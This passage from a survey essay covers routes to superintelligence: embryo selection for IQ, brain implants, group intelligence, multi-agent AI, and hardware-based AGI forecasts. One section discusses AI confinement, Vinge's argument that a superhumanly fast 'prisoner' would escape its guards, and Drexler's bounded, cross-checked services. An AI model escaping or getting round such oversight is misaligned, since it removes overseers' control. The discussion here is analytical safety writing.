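In The Conversation, Bostrom called an indirect route through human enhancement perhaps the most attractive path to machine superintelligence. He did not think enhanced humans could keep up with machines. Enhancement would produce better computer scientists, who would build superintelligent machines sooner, but he preferred a somewhat earlier transition under more competent people to a later one under people like those of 2014.

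This preference rests on the debatable assumption that greater ability would improve judgement about AI at least as much as it sped up AI development. Another participant in the *SRG 4* discussion responded to a similar proposal by saying that more intelligent people can also think of more dangerous ideas. Enhancement would help most if the main obstacle to AI safety were the difficulty of the ideas, and least if people already knew what caution required but competition kept them from acting on it.

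### Drugs and gene editing

Bostrom thought drugs were a much weaker option. Those sold to improve memory or concentration had small and doubtful effects, and he gave an evolutionary reason not to expect dramatic ones. If a small chemical change could make healthy people far more intelligent without drawbacks, a mutation would probably have produced the same change long ago and spread, because its carriers would have left more descendants.

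The argument allows exceptions. A change that used more energy might have been fatal in a famine but harmless where food is plentiful. Evolution also selects for having surviving children rather than for mathematical ability. Nor does the argument cover repairing a deficiency. A participant in the *SRG 4* discussion put the average gain from treating iodine deficiency at 3 to 4 IQ points, about as much as choosing the best of ten embryos with the scores available in 2022. Iodised salt costs a few cents per person per year.

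Embryo selection largely avoids the evolutionary objection because it uses differences that already exist between people. When thousands of variants each have a tiny effect, natural selection removes the unfavourable ones very slowly. Everyone also carries rare harmful mutations, perhaps hundreds. Bostrom suggested that a future laboratory might correct these in an embryo, which he compared to spell-checking.

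Gene editing could in principle make such changes directly, without many embryos. But *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online cost analysis based on the technology of 2016 and 2017, explains that each edit adds little, that editors can damage DNA elsewhere, and that a polygenic score often identifies a variant that is only near the one responsible. In the model with 10,000 equal variants, changing one copy adds 0.15 points, so a gain of 15 points would take about 100 correct edits in the right places. Writing an entire genome from scratch would avoid the limit on edits, at an estimated cost of around $1 billion.

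### From Karavani's estimate to the companies of 2026

In 2014 the best published genetic scores predicted only 1% or 2% of the variation in intelligence. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues estimated in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) that the top-scoring embryo would be about 2.5 IQ points above the average embryo. They stressed that adult IQs would still vary widely around the prediction.

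Companies had begun to sell the method by then, at first mainly for health. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* cites a calculation by the company Genomic Prediction that choosing the lowest-risk embryo of five would cut a typical 30% chance of type 2 diabetes to 20%. The first baby chosen with polygenic scores was born in 2020. Testing ten embryos would have cost about $3,500 at 2016 prices, on top of the cost of IVF.

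Nucleus Genomics, an American company, now includes intelligence in its predictions. In September 2026 it presented a model that uses about 7 million genetic variants and, by its account, explains 19% of the cognitive differences within families. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports the company's headline figure, an expected gap of 14.3 IQ points between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. For parents who would otherwise have taken an embryo at random, the relevant figure is the gain over the average, which the company puts at 7.2 points. The formula above gives a similar gain of 7.1 points, assuming the 19% is correct.

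A polygenic score can predict test results accurately partly because it reflects upbringing. Children of well-educated parents inherit their genes and also grow up in their homes, so a variant may be associated with high test results without causing them. *What do polygenic scores really predict*, from King's College London, describes a study of twins from age 7 to 26 that separated differences within families from differences between families, which also reflect things like wealth. Embryos of the same parents would grow up in the same home, so only a score's accuracy within families matters for choosing among them.

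Within-family tests have been fairly encouraging. One commercial score, tested on 4,642 sibling pairs in the UK Biobank, a large British health database, correlated with test results at 0.41 in the population and 0.36 within families. It therefore kept most of its accuracy within families. However, its developers kept the method secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders cannot fully verify the result.

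Nucleus's 19% also exceeds an earlier estimate of the limit. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a geneticist's critique, used a 2022 study of siblings to put the highest possible accuracy for IQ at 14%, when existing polygenic scores reached 4.9%. Noisy tests may explain part of the difference. The UK Biobank's reasoning test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, and people's results on two occasions correlate at only about 0.6. If the 14% came from tests this noisy, the limit for the underlying ability would be 0.14/0.6, or about 23%.

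The dispute matters less to parents than losses during IVF. With ten embryos, a limit of 14% allows a gain of 6.1 points and a limit of 23% allows 7.8, but the top embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated that selecting from ten embryos using the best score of 2016 could gain about 3 points. The gain was only 0.4 to 0.7 points in its simulation based on two groups of real patients, who often had few embryos to choose from. If the same proportion were lost today, Nucleus's 7.2 points would fall to between 1 and 2.

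### Scientific and ethical objections

Professional bodies have objected to the sale of these predictions. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening had too little evidence of safety and benefit for clinical use, and that choosing traits such as intelligence was outside reproductive medicine. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, an American advertising watchdog, found that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, notes that scientists are divided.

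The watchdog's point is compatible with selection raising IQ on average. Even if the score explains 19% of sibling differences in IQ, the embryo chosen from ten would have nearly a one in four chance of ending up with an IQ below the average expected for the family's children. Selection only improves the odds of a higher IQ, and advertisements that suggest more are misleading.

No study has followed selected children to adulthood, so every estimated gain comes from a model. Ordinary siblings provide a natural experiment, because chance decides which variants each one gets. This is good evidence for small gains but poor evidence for repeated selection, which would create combinations that no sibling has ever had. Nucleus also tested its model on siblings of European ancestry, and genetic scores are usually less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people used to build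 them. Variants linked to intelligence may also raise the risk of some disorder. Companies can include health when they rank embryos, but each added trait weakens selection for the others. *What embryo selection can’t do (yet)* estimates that choosing among many traits would take dozens or hundreds of embryos.

The ethical debate is partly about eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who reproduces. Supporters of selection usually answer that the old programmes relied on state coercion, whereas parents would now choose freely. The philosopher Robert Sparrow doubts that the old and new practices are so different. In *A not so new eugenics*, he argues that the philosophers John Harris and Julian Savulescu judge actions by their consequences, which is hard to reconcile with leaving parents free to refuse an enhancement that would do good. This objection works against their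 moral theory, but someone who values parental freedom for its own sake can avoid it.

Parents may also be less free to choose than they appear. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) argues that screening companies push parents to help their children compete from the start of life. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) adds that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford. Public funding could reduce this inequality, but it would probably increase the pressure on parents. At present, both concerns apply more to what parents believe they are buying than to the actual gains, which are small compared with the ordinary differences between siblings.

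Sparrow named repeated embryo selection "in vitro eugenics" in an article that *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection* reproduces in part. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledged that the resulting children would be less closely related to the people who raised them and more closely related to one another. Avoiding inbreeding would require many donors or using some of the selection to prevent it. They expected the weaker genetic tie to deter parents, though the high cost of developing the cell lines could be spread over many children.

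### Too slow to come first

A child born in 2027 from an embryo selected in 2026 would turn 21 in 2048. They could realistically start contributing to research in the late 2040s at the earliest, and most scientists take several more years to become fully productive. The first such group would also be small, with average gains of a few IQ points at most.

Repeated selection would take longer still. *Iterated embryo selection* cites a median forecast of 2033, from the prediction site Metaculus, for the first birth from stem-cell-derived eggs or sperm. Even if a laboratory skipped safety trials and began ten six-month rounds of selection that year, it would finish in 2038. The children would be born around 2039 and could start research around 2060.

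The timing was already tight when Shulman and Bostrom wrote. A child selected in 2014 would be about 25 in 2040, the median date for human-level machines in Müller and Bostrom's poll of experts. Such children could have influenced AI only if parents had adopted selection almost immediately, using genetic scores that barely worked, or if AI had taken considerably longer than those experts expected. Bostrom was right that the route would be slow, but his hope that abler people would oversee the arrival of machine intelligence depended on a delay he had no strong reason to predict.

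Biological enhancement may still be possible. Polygenic scores have improved faster than many critics expected, and no known law of genetics limits human intelligence to its present level. The obstacles to large gains are growing eggs and sperm safely, learning whether genetic effects still add up far outside the normal range, and persuading parents to take part. A worldwide halt to advanced AI lasting several decades would give biologists time to work on these problems, and Yudkowsky now argues for augmenting humans before anyone builds a superintelligence. Without such a halt, people will have made most of the important decisions about AI before the children selected as embryos today grow up.

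## Brain-computer interfaces and networks of people

Selected embryos would need at least two decades to grow into researchers. Two other routes on Vinge's list would help adults who are already working by connecting them more closely to computers or to one another. Vinge called this intelligence amplification and thought it was very likely a much easier route than pure AI.

Vinge expected that building on people would be easier than first working out what people are and then building machines with all the same abilities, because he thought the hardest problems in developing intelligence were already solved in humans. He thought that someone with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably already get the top score on any written intelligence test.

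### Engelbart's programme

The idea of amplification was already three decades old. Douglas Engelbart was an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute when he wrote *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force that proposed a research programme on using computers to help people think. A shorter version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions.

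Engelbart started from the fact that people receive information through limited senses and act on the world through limited "motor channels", such as the hands and voice. He wanted to improve a person's language, tools, methods and training together, as one system, rather than widen those channels through surgery. His team would build tools for its own work first, so that each improvement helped produce the next. In 1968 he publicly demonstrated a computer system with a mouse, linked documents and shared editing over a distance.

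Vinge's 1993 paper does not cite Engelbart, but several projects it recommends, such as software that makes a team more effective than its members, continue Engelbart's programme. Vinge added the claim that such work could lead to superhuman intelligence.

Vinge suggested that chess tournaments admit teams of humans and computers, to find out whether a team could beat either alone. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament of this kind against teams that included grandmasters. Chess programs kept improving, however, and the best now gain little from a human partner. Human judgement may stay useful for longer in work with less clearly defined goals.

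Vinge's comparison also assumed that AI developers would have to understand what people are. Gradient descent let them skip most of that work, so Vinge could have been wrong that amplifying human intelligence was easier than building AI, even if he judged the difficulty of amplification correctly.

### Bostrom's objections to interfaces

A brain-computer interface passes signals directly between a brain and a computer. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that implanted electrodes can cause infection or bleeding, move out of place, or impair thinking. He cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with implants did worse than a comparison group on some tests of verbal fluency, attention and memory. Patients may accept such risks to regain a lost ability, but healthy people would need a large benefit to justify them.

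Bostrom thought healthy people could get most of the benefits of a brain-computer interface by using a computer without an implant. The retina already sends nearly 10 million bits a second to the brain, which has a large visual system to interpret them. More data would not make anyone think faster unless the parts of the brain that make sense of it also improved, and those parts are most of the brain. Replacing them with something better would amount to building an AGI, which would work just as well without being implanted in a person.

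He also doubted that interfaces would let people exchange thoughts directly. Computers can exchange files because they use standard formats, but each brain develops its own way of representing ideas. An interface would have to translate one brain's patterns into another's, which is roughly what language already does.

Vinge foresaw part of this difficulty. He guessed that a connection to the optic nerve could carry about a million bits a second, but only with many precisely placed electrodes. He thought it would be far harder to add a high-speed channel to those the brain already has. He suggested growing the interface together with the brain of an embryo, starting with animals. In humans, this approach would make interfaces at least as slow a route as genetic enhancement.

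### What implants could do by 2026

The best evidence about long-term use comes from a 45-year-old man paralysed by ALS, which had also made his speech very hard to understand. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, a neural network converts the recorded signals into probabilities for English speech sounds every 80 milliseconds. A language model then finds the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000.

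He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and kept a full-time job. He communicated almost two million words, at an average of 56 a minute. When researchers asked him to repeat sentences from a screen, the latest decoder got over 99% of the words right. In everyday use, he rated 53% of sentences completely correct as first decoded and corrected another 13% himself.

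Other implants have been faster. IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) reports that one participant in a trial by Elon Musk's company Neuralink reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with 5.8% of words wrong. Neuralink did not specify the task. A review, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, gives an earlier record of 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words.

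The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister provide a way to put these speeds on one scale. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, they estimated how much information people express through many kinds of behaviour, and typically found about 10 bits a second. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that this measure counts only choices that change the outcome of a task. Pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder does not. English text carries about one bit per character, because context makes most letters easy to guess. At five characters per word, the rate is

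bits per second = words per minute × 5 ÷ 60

| Method | Words per minute | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 | 3 |
| Implant in everyday use at home | 56 | 4.7 |
| Implant in the Neuralink trial | 75 | 6.3 |
| Implant with a vocabulary of 1,024 words | 78 | 6.5 |
| Fast typing on a keyboard | 120 | 10 |
| Conversation | 160 | 13 |

Correcting these rates for errors would lower the figures for implants somewhat. The implants are faster than typing on a smartphone but only about a third to a half as fast as conversation. They restore much of a lost ability, which matters a great deal to someone who cannot speak, but they give a healthy person no reason to have surgery.

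Developers still test implants on people with disabilities. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink had worked with more than 30 participants by late November 2026, when American regulators approved a larger trial. Another company, Paradromics, says it wants to "restore and enhance" human abilities, but its first participant has a motor neuron disease and used the implant to talk with her grandchildren.

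Brain-computer interfaces that avoid surgery are currently much less accurate than those that require it. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) describes a system that uses magnetic brain scans to work out what healthy volunteers are typing. It got 29% of characters wrong on average, an error that taking the text directly from the volunteers' keyboards would have avoided.

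Bostrom's point about private meanings has mattered less than expected for speech implants, which mainly read the brain's commands to the mouth and throat. These commands correspond to sounds that all speakers of a language share, so the implants need not decode ideas. Jiang notes that other systems have reconstructed some of the meaning of language that people hear or imagine. Sending a complex idea into another brain would be much harder.

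### Whether interfaces could help people keep pace with AI

Musk founded Neuralink in 2016. Vance reports in *The Merge* that Musk expects humans and machines to become one. The company says it aims to increase the bandwidth between people and machines and achieve a symbiosis with AI. The argument is that people think much faster than they can speak or type, so a faster connection would let them use AI almost as part of their own minds.

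Jiang doubts that the gains would grow in proportion to the number of electrodes. An implant can record a vast amount of brain activity, but only some of it can be decoded, and the person means to express only some of that. For example, the implant might detect a word that someone considers and then rejects. Choosing what to say also takes time. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions a second about which way to turn it, while their hands and practised habits take care of thousands of details.

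A supporter of interfaces can reply that all these measurements come from people acting through slow bodies. People might have faster streams of thought that no behaviour reveals, and Jiang accepts that this is an open question. At 10 bits a second, a person can still choose among 1,024 options every second, which might be enough to direct a capable AI.

But directing an AI well also requires understanding what it has done, and a faster output channel does not help with that. If computers outside the brain did most of the understanding too, the person and computers together might well be superintelligent, but mainly because of the AI. Interfaces could still make people better at using AI, even if superintelligence first arrives by another route.

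### The global brain

Vinge's other form of amplification would connect people to one another. Supporters of the "global brain" idea compare people and computers to neurons, and the links between them to neural connections. In 1996 the Belgian researchers Francis Heylighen and Johan Bollen proposed a web whose links would grow stronger when people followed them, as connections in the brain grow stronger with use. The network could then learn from its users even if none of them understood all of it.

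Some supporters also define intelligence differently. David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute describe it as a process of self-organisation in a changing environment, which need not have a fixed goal. Goertzel contrasts them with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who treated an intelligent system as one that maximises a reward. On Weinbaum and Veitas's view, the internet could become more intelligent without "waking up" as a single mind. Their view also makes the forecast hard to test, because almost any growth in the network could count as success.

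Bostrom defined collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general fields. Companies and scientific communities already solve problems that no individual could. He thought better organisation and communication could raise this ability, especially for problems that people can split into parts and work on separately.

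He doubted that the internet would become superintelligent on its own. But he thought it conceivable that a web with almost everything needed for superintelligence might achieve it once someone added a missing ingredient, and he noted that this would be a form of AI.

Something a little like this happened. People filled the internet with text that developers could use to train neural networks, though the internet itself did not wake up. People's shared judgements were also useful. For GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, OpenAI collected about 8 million web pages linked from posts on the forum Reddit with a score of at least three. Users' votes served as a rough filter for quality, though they had voted for other reasons.

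Vinge was partly right about the internet. In 1993 he wrote that people vastly underestimated its power and that it was progressing faster than anything else on his list of projects for amplifying human intelligence. But he expected its millions of human users to remain part of the resulting intelligence, whereas a trained language model can work without them.

### Experiments on group intelligence

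If better organisation could make groups much more intelligent, networks of people might have been an easy route to superintelligence. The psychologist Anita Woolley and colleagues tested part of this idea in 2010, with 699 people in groups of two to five. The groups solved puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and negotiated over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and in the first of two studies a single factor explained 43% of the variation in results.

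This factor correlated only weakly (0.15) with the average intelligence of a group's members, and somewhat more strongly (0.26) with how well they read other people's emotions. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking did worse (a correlation of −0.41). Woolley and colleagues concluded that groups have a collective intelligence, which might be easier to raise than the intelligence of individuals.

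Later studies disagreed. In 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three experiments with 312 people, in which individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from taking turns to speak. The same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and found little support for a general factor in group performance. Woolley and others replied in 2021 with data from 1,356 groups, which again supported a general factor. The way members worked together predicted a group's score on this factor better than their individual skill did.

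The 2021 analysis is much larger, but it is not an independent check, because Woolley and Thomas Malone, one of her co-authors from 2010, took part in it. The dispute also has limited bearing on superintelligence, because all these experiments compared small groups with other small groups on fairly short tasks. Even if Woolley is right, the results do not suggest that better organisation could make a group far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field.

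### Drexler's services and teams of AI agents

A collective can also consist of machines. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, described a large set of AI services, each of which would do a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might design a machine part, for example, and another might test the design. Many writers before him had pictured superintelligence as a single agent with long-term goals.

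Some of the services would develop new ones, so AI could improve AI quickly without any one program rewriting itself. Together, the services could do everything expected of a superintelligence. Drexler thought this would be safer because people could inspect results between steps and use some services to check others.

Eric Drexler, who later proposed building AI as a collection of bounded services, had earlier argued that people could confine superhuman machines and still use their results safely. Vinge replied in a 1993 paper that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would eventually find a way out. Bounded services partly avoid this objection, because none of them needs a lasting goal that would give it a reason to escape. But customers may prefer agents that pursue a goal for weeks without supervision, and a collection of services may behave like such an agent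 even if no single service does.

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described an experiment in which he had a team of 16 AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions over about two weeks, at a cost of about $20,000. The compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor, but it relied on an existing compiler for one start-up step, and the programs it produced ran slowly.

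No agent was in charge. Each copy claimed a task by writing a short note in a shared folder, did the work, merged it with the rest and chose another task. This worked well while there were many separate bugs to fix. When the agents tried to compile Linux, a single very large task, they all hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler handle most of the files, chosen at random, so that the agents found bugs in different files.

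The bounded tasks and automatic tests resemble Drexler's services, but the workers were copies of one general model that could take on whatever role the project needed, whereas Drexler pictured many specialised systems. Copying avoided the need to train specialists but gave all the workers similar blind spots. The experiment supports Bostrom's view that collectives do best on problems that divide easily into parts, and a person still had to work out how to divide the hardest one.

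## Forecasts from brain-scale hardware: Moravec, Bostrom in 1998, and Legg

Some early forecasters started from computer hardware instead of a design for a mind. They estimated how many operations a second the human brain performs, extended the trend in computer speed to see when machines would match it, and argued that a machine that fast could learn much as a child does. The roboticist Hans Moravec, Bostrom, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and DeepMind's Shane Legg all made versions of this argument. Their forecasts deserve a close look because AI later succeeded through learning and large amounts of computing.

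### Counting the brain's operations

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, counted signals between neurons:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals a second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

Bostrom treated each bit as one operation and rounded the result to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

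Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power by comparing the retina with robot vision programs that do the same job. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each indicating an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and it handles about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1 million × 10, or 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

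The last step is the least certain. Moravec scaled by volume, but according to his paper the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion. Scaling by neuron count would multiply the retina's figure by only 1,000 and give 10¹². In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalled that an earlier calculation of his that scaled by neurons had given 10¹³. Volume may be the better measure, since neurons with many connections take up more room, but the choice alone can change the answer a hundredfold.

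Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, it examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each. Matching it would therefore have taken about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded plausible too.

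### From operations to dates

The fastest computer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. If speed doubles every d years, the wait for a machine that performs R operations a second is

years = d × log₂(R ÷ 1.5 × 10¹²)

Reaching 10¹⁴ takes about six doublings. Bostrom put this at 2004 if speed doubled every year and 2008 if it doubled every 18 months. Reaching the unrounded upper figure, 2.5 × 10¹⁷, takes just over 17 doublings, which matches his later dates of 2015 and 2024. He added up to ten years for AI researchers to get access to such machines, and he did not trust the trend much beyond 2012.

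Bostrom's hardware dates were accurate. In a 2005 postscript, he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Supercomputers went from 10¹⁵ in 2008 to 10¹⁸ in 2022, and at a steady growth rate they would have passed 10¹⁷ in about 2017. Human-level AI did not arrive when supercomputers reached 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁷.

Bostrom and Moravec also attributed AI's disappointing progress to weak hardware. According to Moravec, computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but falling budgets kept AI researchers on machines that ran about a million instructions a second. After 1990 their machines got faster, and their programs improved and began to rely more on learning. Programs that read printed text used hand-made detectors for parts of letters when computers ran 10 million instructions a second, but once computers passed 100 million, the best programs learned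 everything from examples. This history is better evidence for a link between hardware and ability than any count of neurons.

Moravec did not expect anyone to use the first brain-scale supercomputers for AI, because he saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to make one artificial person when there were millions of inexpensive real ones. He expected that to change when such a machine cost about $1,000, which he predicted for the 2020s. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots with such computers to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, so he had separate dates for cheap hardware and human-level AI.

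### A network that learns like a child

Bostrom thought the software would come from neuroscience. He doubted that hand-entered knowledge, as in Cyc, would persuade anyone that superintelligence was near. He preferred a large neural network with a suitable starting structure, a few learning rules copied from the brain, and constant experience through cameras, microphones, touch sensors and robot limbs. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) compared the resulting system to a toddler that would still need an education.

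He cited the cortex's adaptability as evidence that a few rules might be enough. When experimenters rerouted visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, the area began responding to visual features. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If one kind of tissue can learn such different tasks, evolution cannot have specified each ability separately, and researchers would have much less to discover. He offered "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough by about 2012.

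Backpropagation was already the usual way to train networks, but Bostrom rejected it for this purpose. He wrote that it worked for up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training time rose steeply with size. It also needed an exact error for every output, and he could not see what would supply such detailed feedback outside narrow tasks. He thought Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, was closer to what brains do and might scale better, though it would also need rewards and perhaps rules not yet discovered.

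Bostrom was right about the learning network and the hardware it would need, but developers succeeded with backpropagation, the training rule he rejected. His description of it was fair in 1998, when researchers could hardly train networks with more than a few layers. They later found ways to train deeper ones. The compute needed for training still rises steeply with size. If the amount of text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a network ten times larger takes 100 times the compute, and developers paid for it.

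Pretraining on text solved the problem of feedback, because each next token supplies an exact error. Bostrom had looked for a learning method that could work without such detailed feedback, but existing text could already provide it. The data was also much less like a child's experience than he had expected. The year 2012 did turn out to be important, because the image-recognition network AlexNet drew many researchers to deep learning. But AlexNet learned by backpropagation, so its success that year does little to support the guess about neuroscience.

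In his abstract, Bostrom promised a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century. In a March 2008 postscript, he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that there was also a case against. Overall, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

### Kurzweil's and Legg's dates

Kurzweil expected human-level AI in 2029. According to Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Kurzweil estimated around 2001 that matching a brain would take 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and that a $1,000 computer would reach that speed in 2023.

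Legg's forecast depended less on an estimate of the brain's computing power. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post from December 2009, he gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as the mean of his probability distribution, with a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020, two years before they did, and concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle. He thought the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms, and that faster computers would help them search.

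Legg thought neuroscientists already had a fairly good idea of how the brain learns from rewards. He considered the cortex the hard part and doubted that neuroscience would explain it soon enough to help. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce layered models of sequences good enough to do what the cortex does. His candidates included deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network, which graphics cards could already train about 100 times faster than ordinary processors.

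Shulman objected in the comments that a 90% range of only 18 years was too confident when other capable people disagreed, citing the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum. Legg replied that few people followed neuroscience, AGI and hardware trends together. He said those he had asked gave estimates similar to his own, but admitted his sample was probably biased.

| Forecast | Brain's operations per second | When the hardware would arrive | When human-level AI would arrive |
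|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | About 2010, in a supercomputer | About 2010 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 2020s, for about $1,000 | By 2050 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | 2004–08 or 2015–24, in a supercomputer | Possibly by 2033 |
| Kurzweil, about 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2023, for $1,000 | 2029 |
| Legg, 2009 | Not used | 10¹⁸ by 2020, in a supercomputer | 2028 on average |

Moravec's first date for human-level AI is the only one of these forecasts that has clearly failed. Legg has hardly changed his. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he gives even odds that an AI will be able to do the mental tasks most people can by 2028.

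### Running a brain and training one

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil all estimated the computing needed to run a mind that already knows what an adult knows. A neural network first has to learn this, which can take vastly more computing.

Training GPT-3 took far more computation than running it does. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 3.5 × 10¹¹ in total. At three tokens a second, roughly the speed of conversation, the network needs about 10¹² operations a second, a hundredth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. Training it took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations, as many as producing 900 billion tokens, which would take about 9,500 years at that speed.

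Yudkowsky explains in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* why this was easy to miss. A chess program in 1988 had no large training phase, because programmers wrote a search procedure and ran it. He recalls that in 1999 he expected AGIs would learn a lot, but while thinking rather than in a separate phase beforehand. As late as 2007, the leading entry in a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 separate models, because nobody had a standard way to turn much more computing power into one much better model.

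Moravec, however, did write in his 1998 paper that "decoupling training from use" would let robots do more with less. Factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, would process large training sets and copy the resulting settings into many robots. If the robot's computer matched his estimate of 10¹⁴ operations a second for a brain, the factory machine would perform 10¹⁷ a second and about 3 × 10²⁴ in a year, ten times the compute used to train GPT-3. Moravec didn't make this calculation, and based his date for humanlike machines on the price of the computer that would run them.

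The same idea undermines his reason for waiting. If one expensive training run can supply millions of robots, a supercomputer used for AI can produce many artificial people rather than one. Companies later spent far more than $20 million on training because they could sell access to the trained models to many customers.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, based her forecast on the cost of training. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her main formula is

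training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses for each second of thinking at human speed. P is its number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs. H, the horizon length, is how many seconds of thinking the model must do before its performance can be judged. The horizon is very short for predicting a word but might be years for learning to run a company.

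Cotra's central estimate for the brain was about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Her sources suggested that a synapse carries between 0.1 and 2 signals a second, far fewer than Bostrom's 100. She allowed an artificial network ten times the brain's compute, so F was about 10¹⁶, and P came to about 3 × 10¹⁴. Yudkowsky uses a round figure of 10¹³ training examples for her model. With that figure, a horizon of 100 seconds gives 10³¹ FLOP, and a horizon of about three years gives 10³⁷. Her own medians ran from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. A computer with Bostrom's 10¹⁷ operations a second would need about three million years to complete even the lowest.

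She combined these estimates with others based on the computing a brain does in one lifetime, the information in the human genome, and the computing done by animal brains during evolution. She then projected how fast prices would fall, budgets would grow and algorithms would improve. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Biological Anchors* (2022), gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

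### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues that Cotra repeated Moravec's mistake with a different biological number. He compares it to predicting that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, roughly the power a brain uses. Brains and computers use energy too differently for that figure to help predict AGI, and he thinks they use computation just as differently.

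In Yudkowsky's view, the date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Only available computing has a trend to plot. Knowledge can also change the method, as when training by gradient descent replaced hand-written search. A forecaster in 1988 could not have included that change, and Yudkowsky expected another if AGI took until 2050. He also doubted the present method, and mostly expected a GPT network scaled up to the size of a brain to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.

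Defenders of the report replied that it gives a rough upper limit on the date. If training a huge network would work, someone will probably build transformative AI by the time they can afford that method, even if they use a cheaper one. A new method would then bring the date forward without making the calculation useless. Yudkowsky answered that the limit holds only if the expensive method works. He also wrote that there was "some justice" in the complaint that he had called the estimate both uninformative and too late. He then separated the two claims, saying that the anchors provide very little information about timing and that his own view of AI gave earlier dates.

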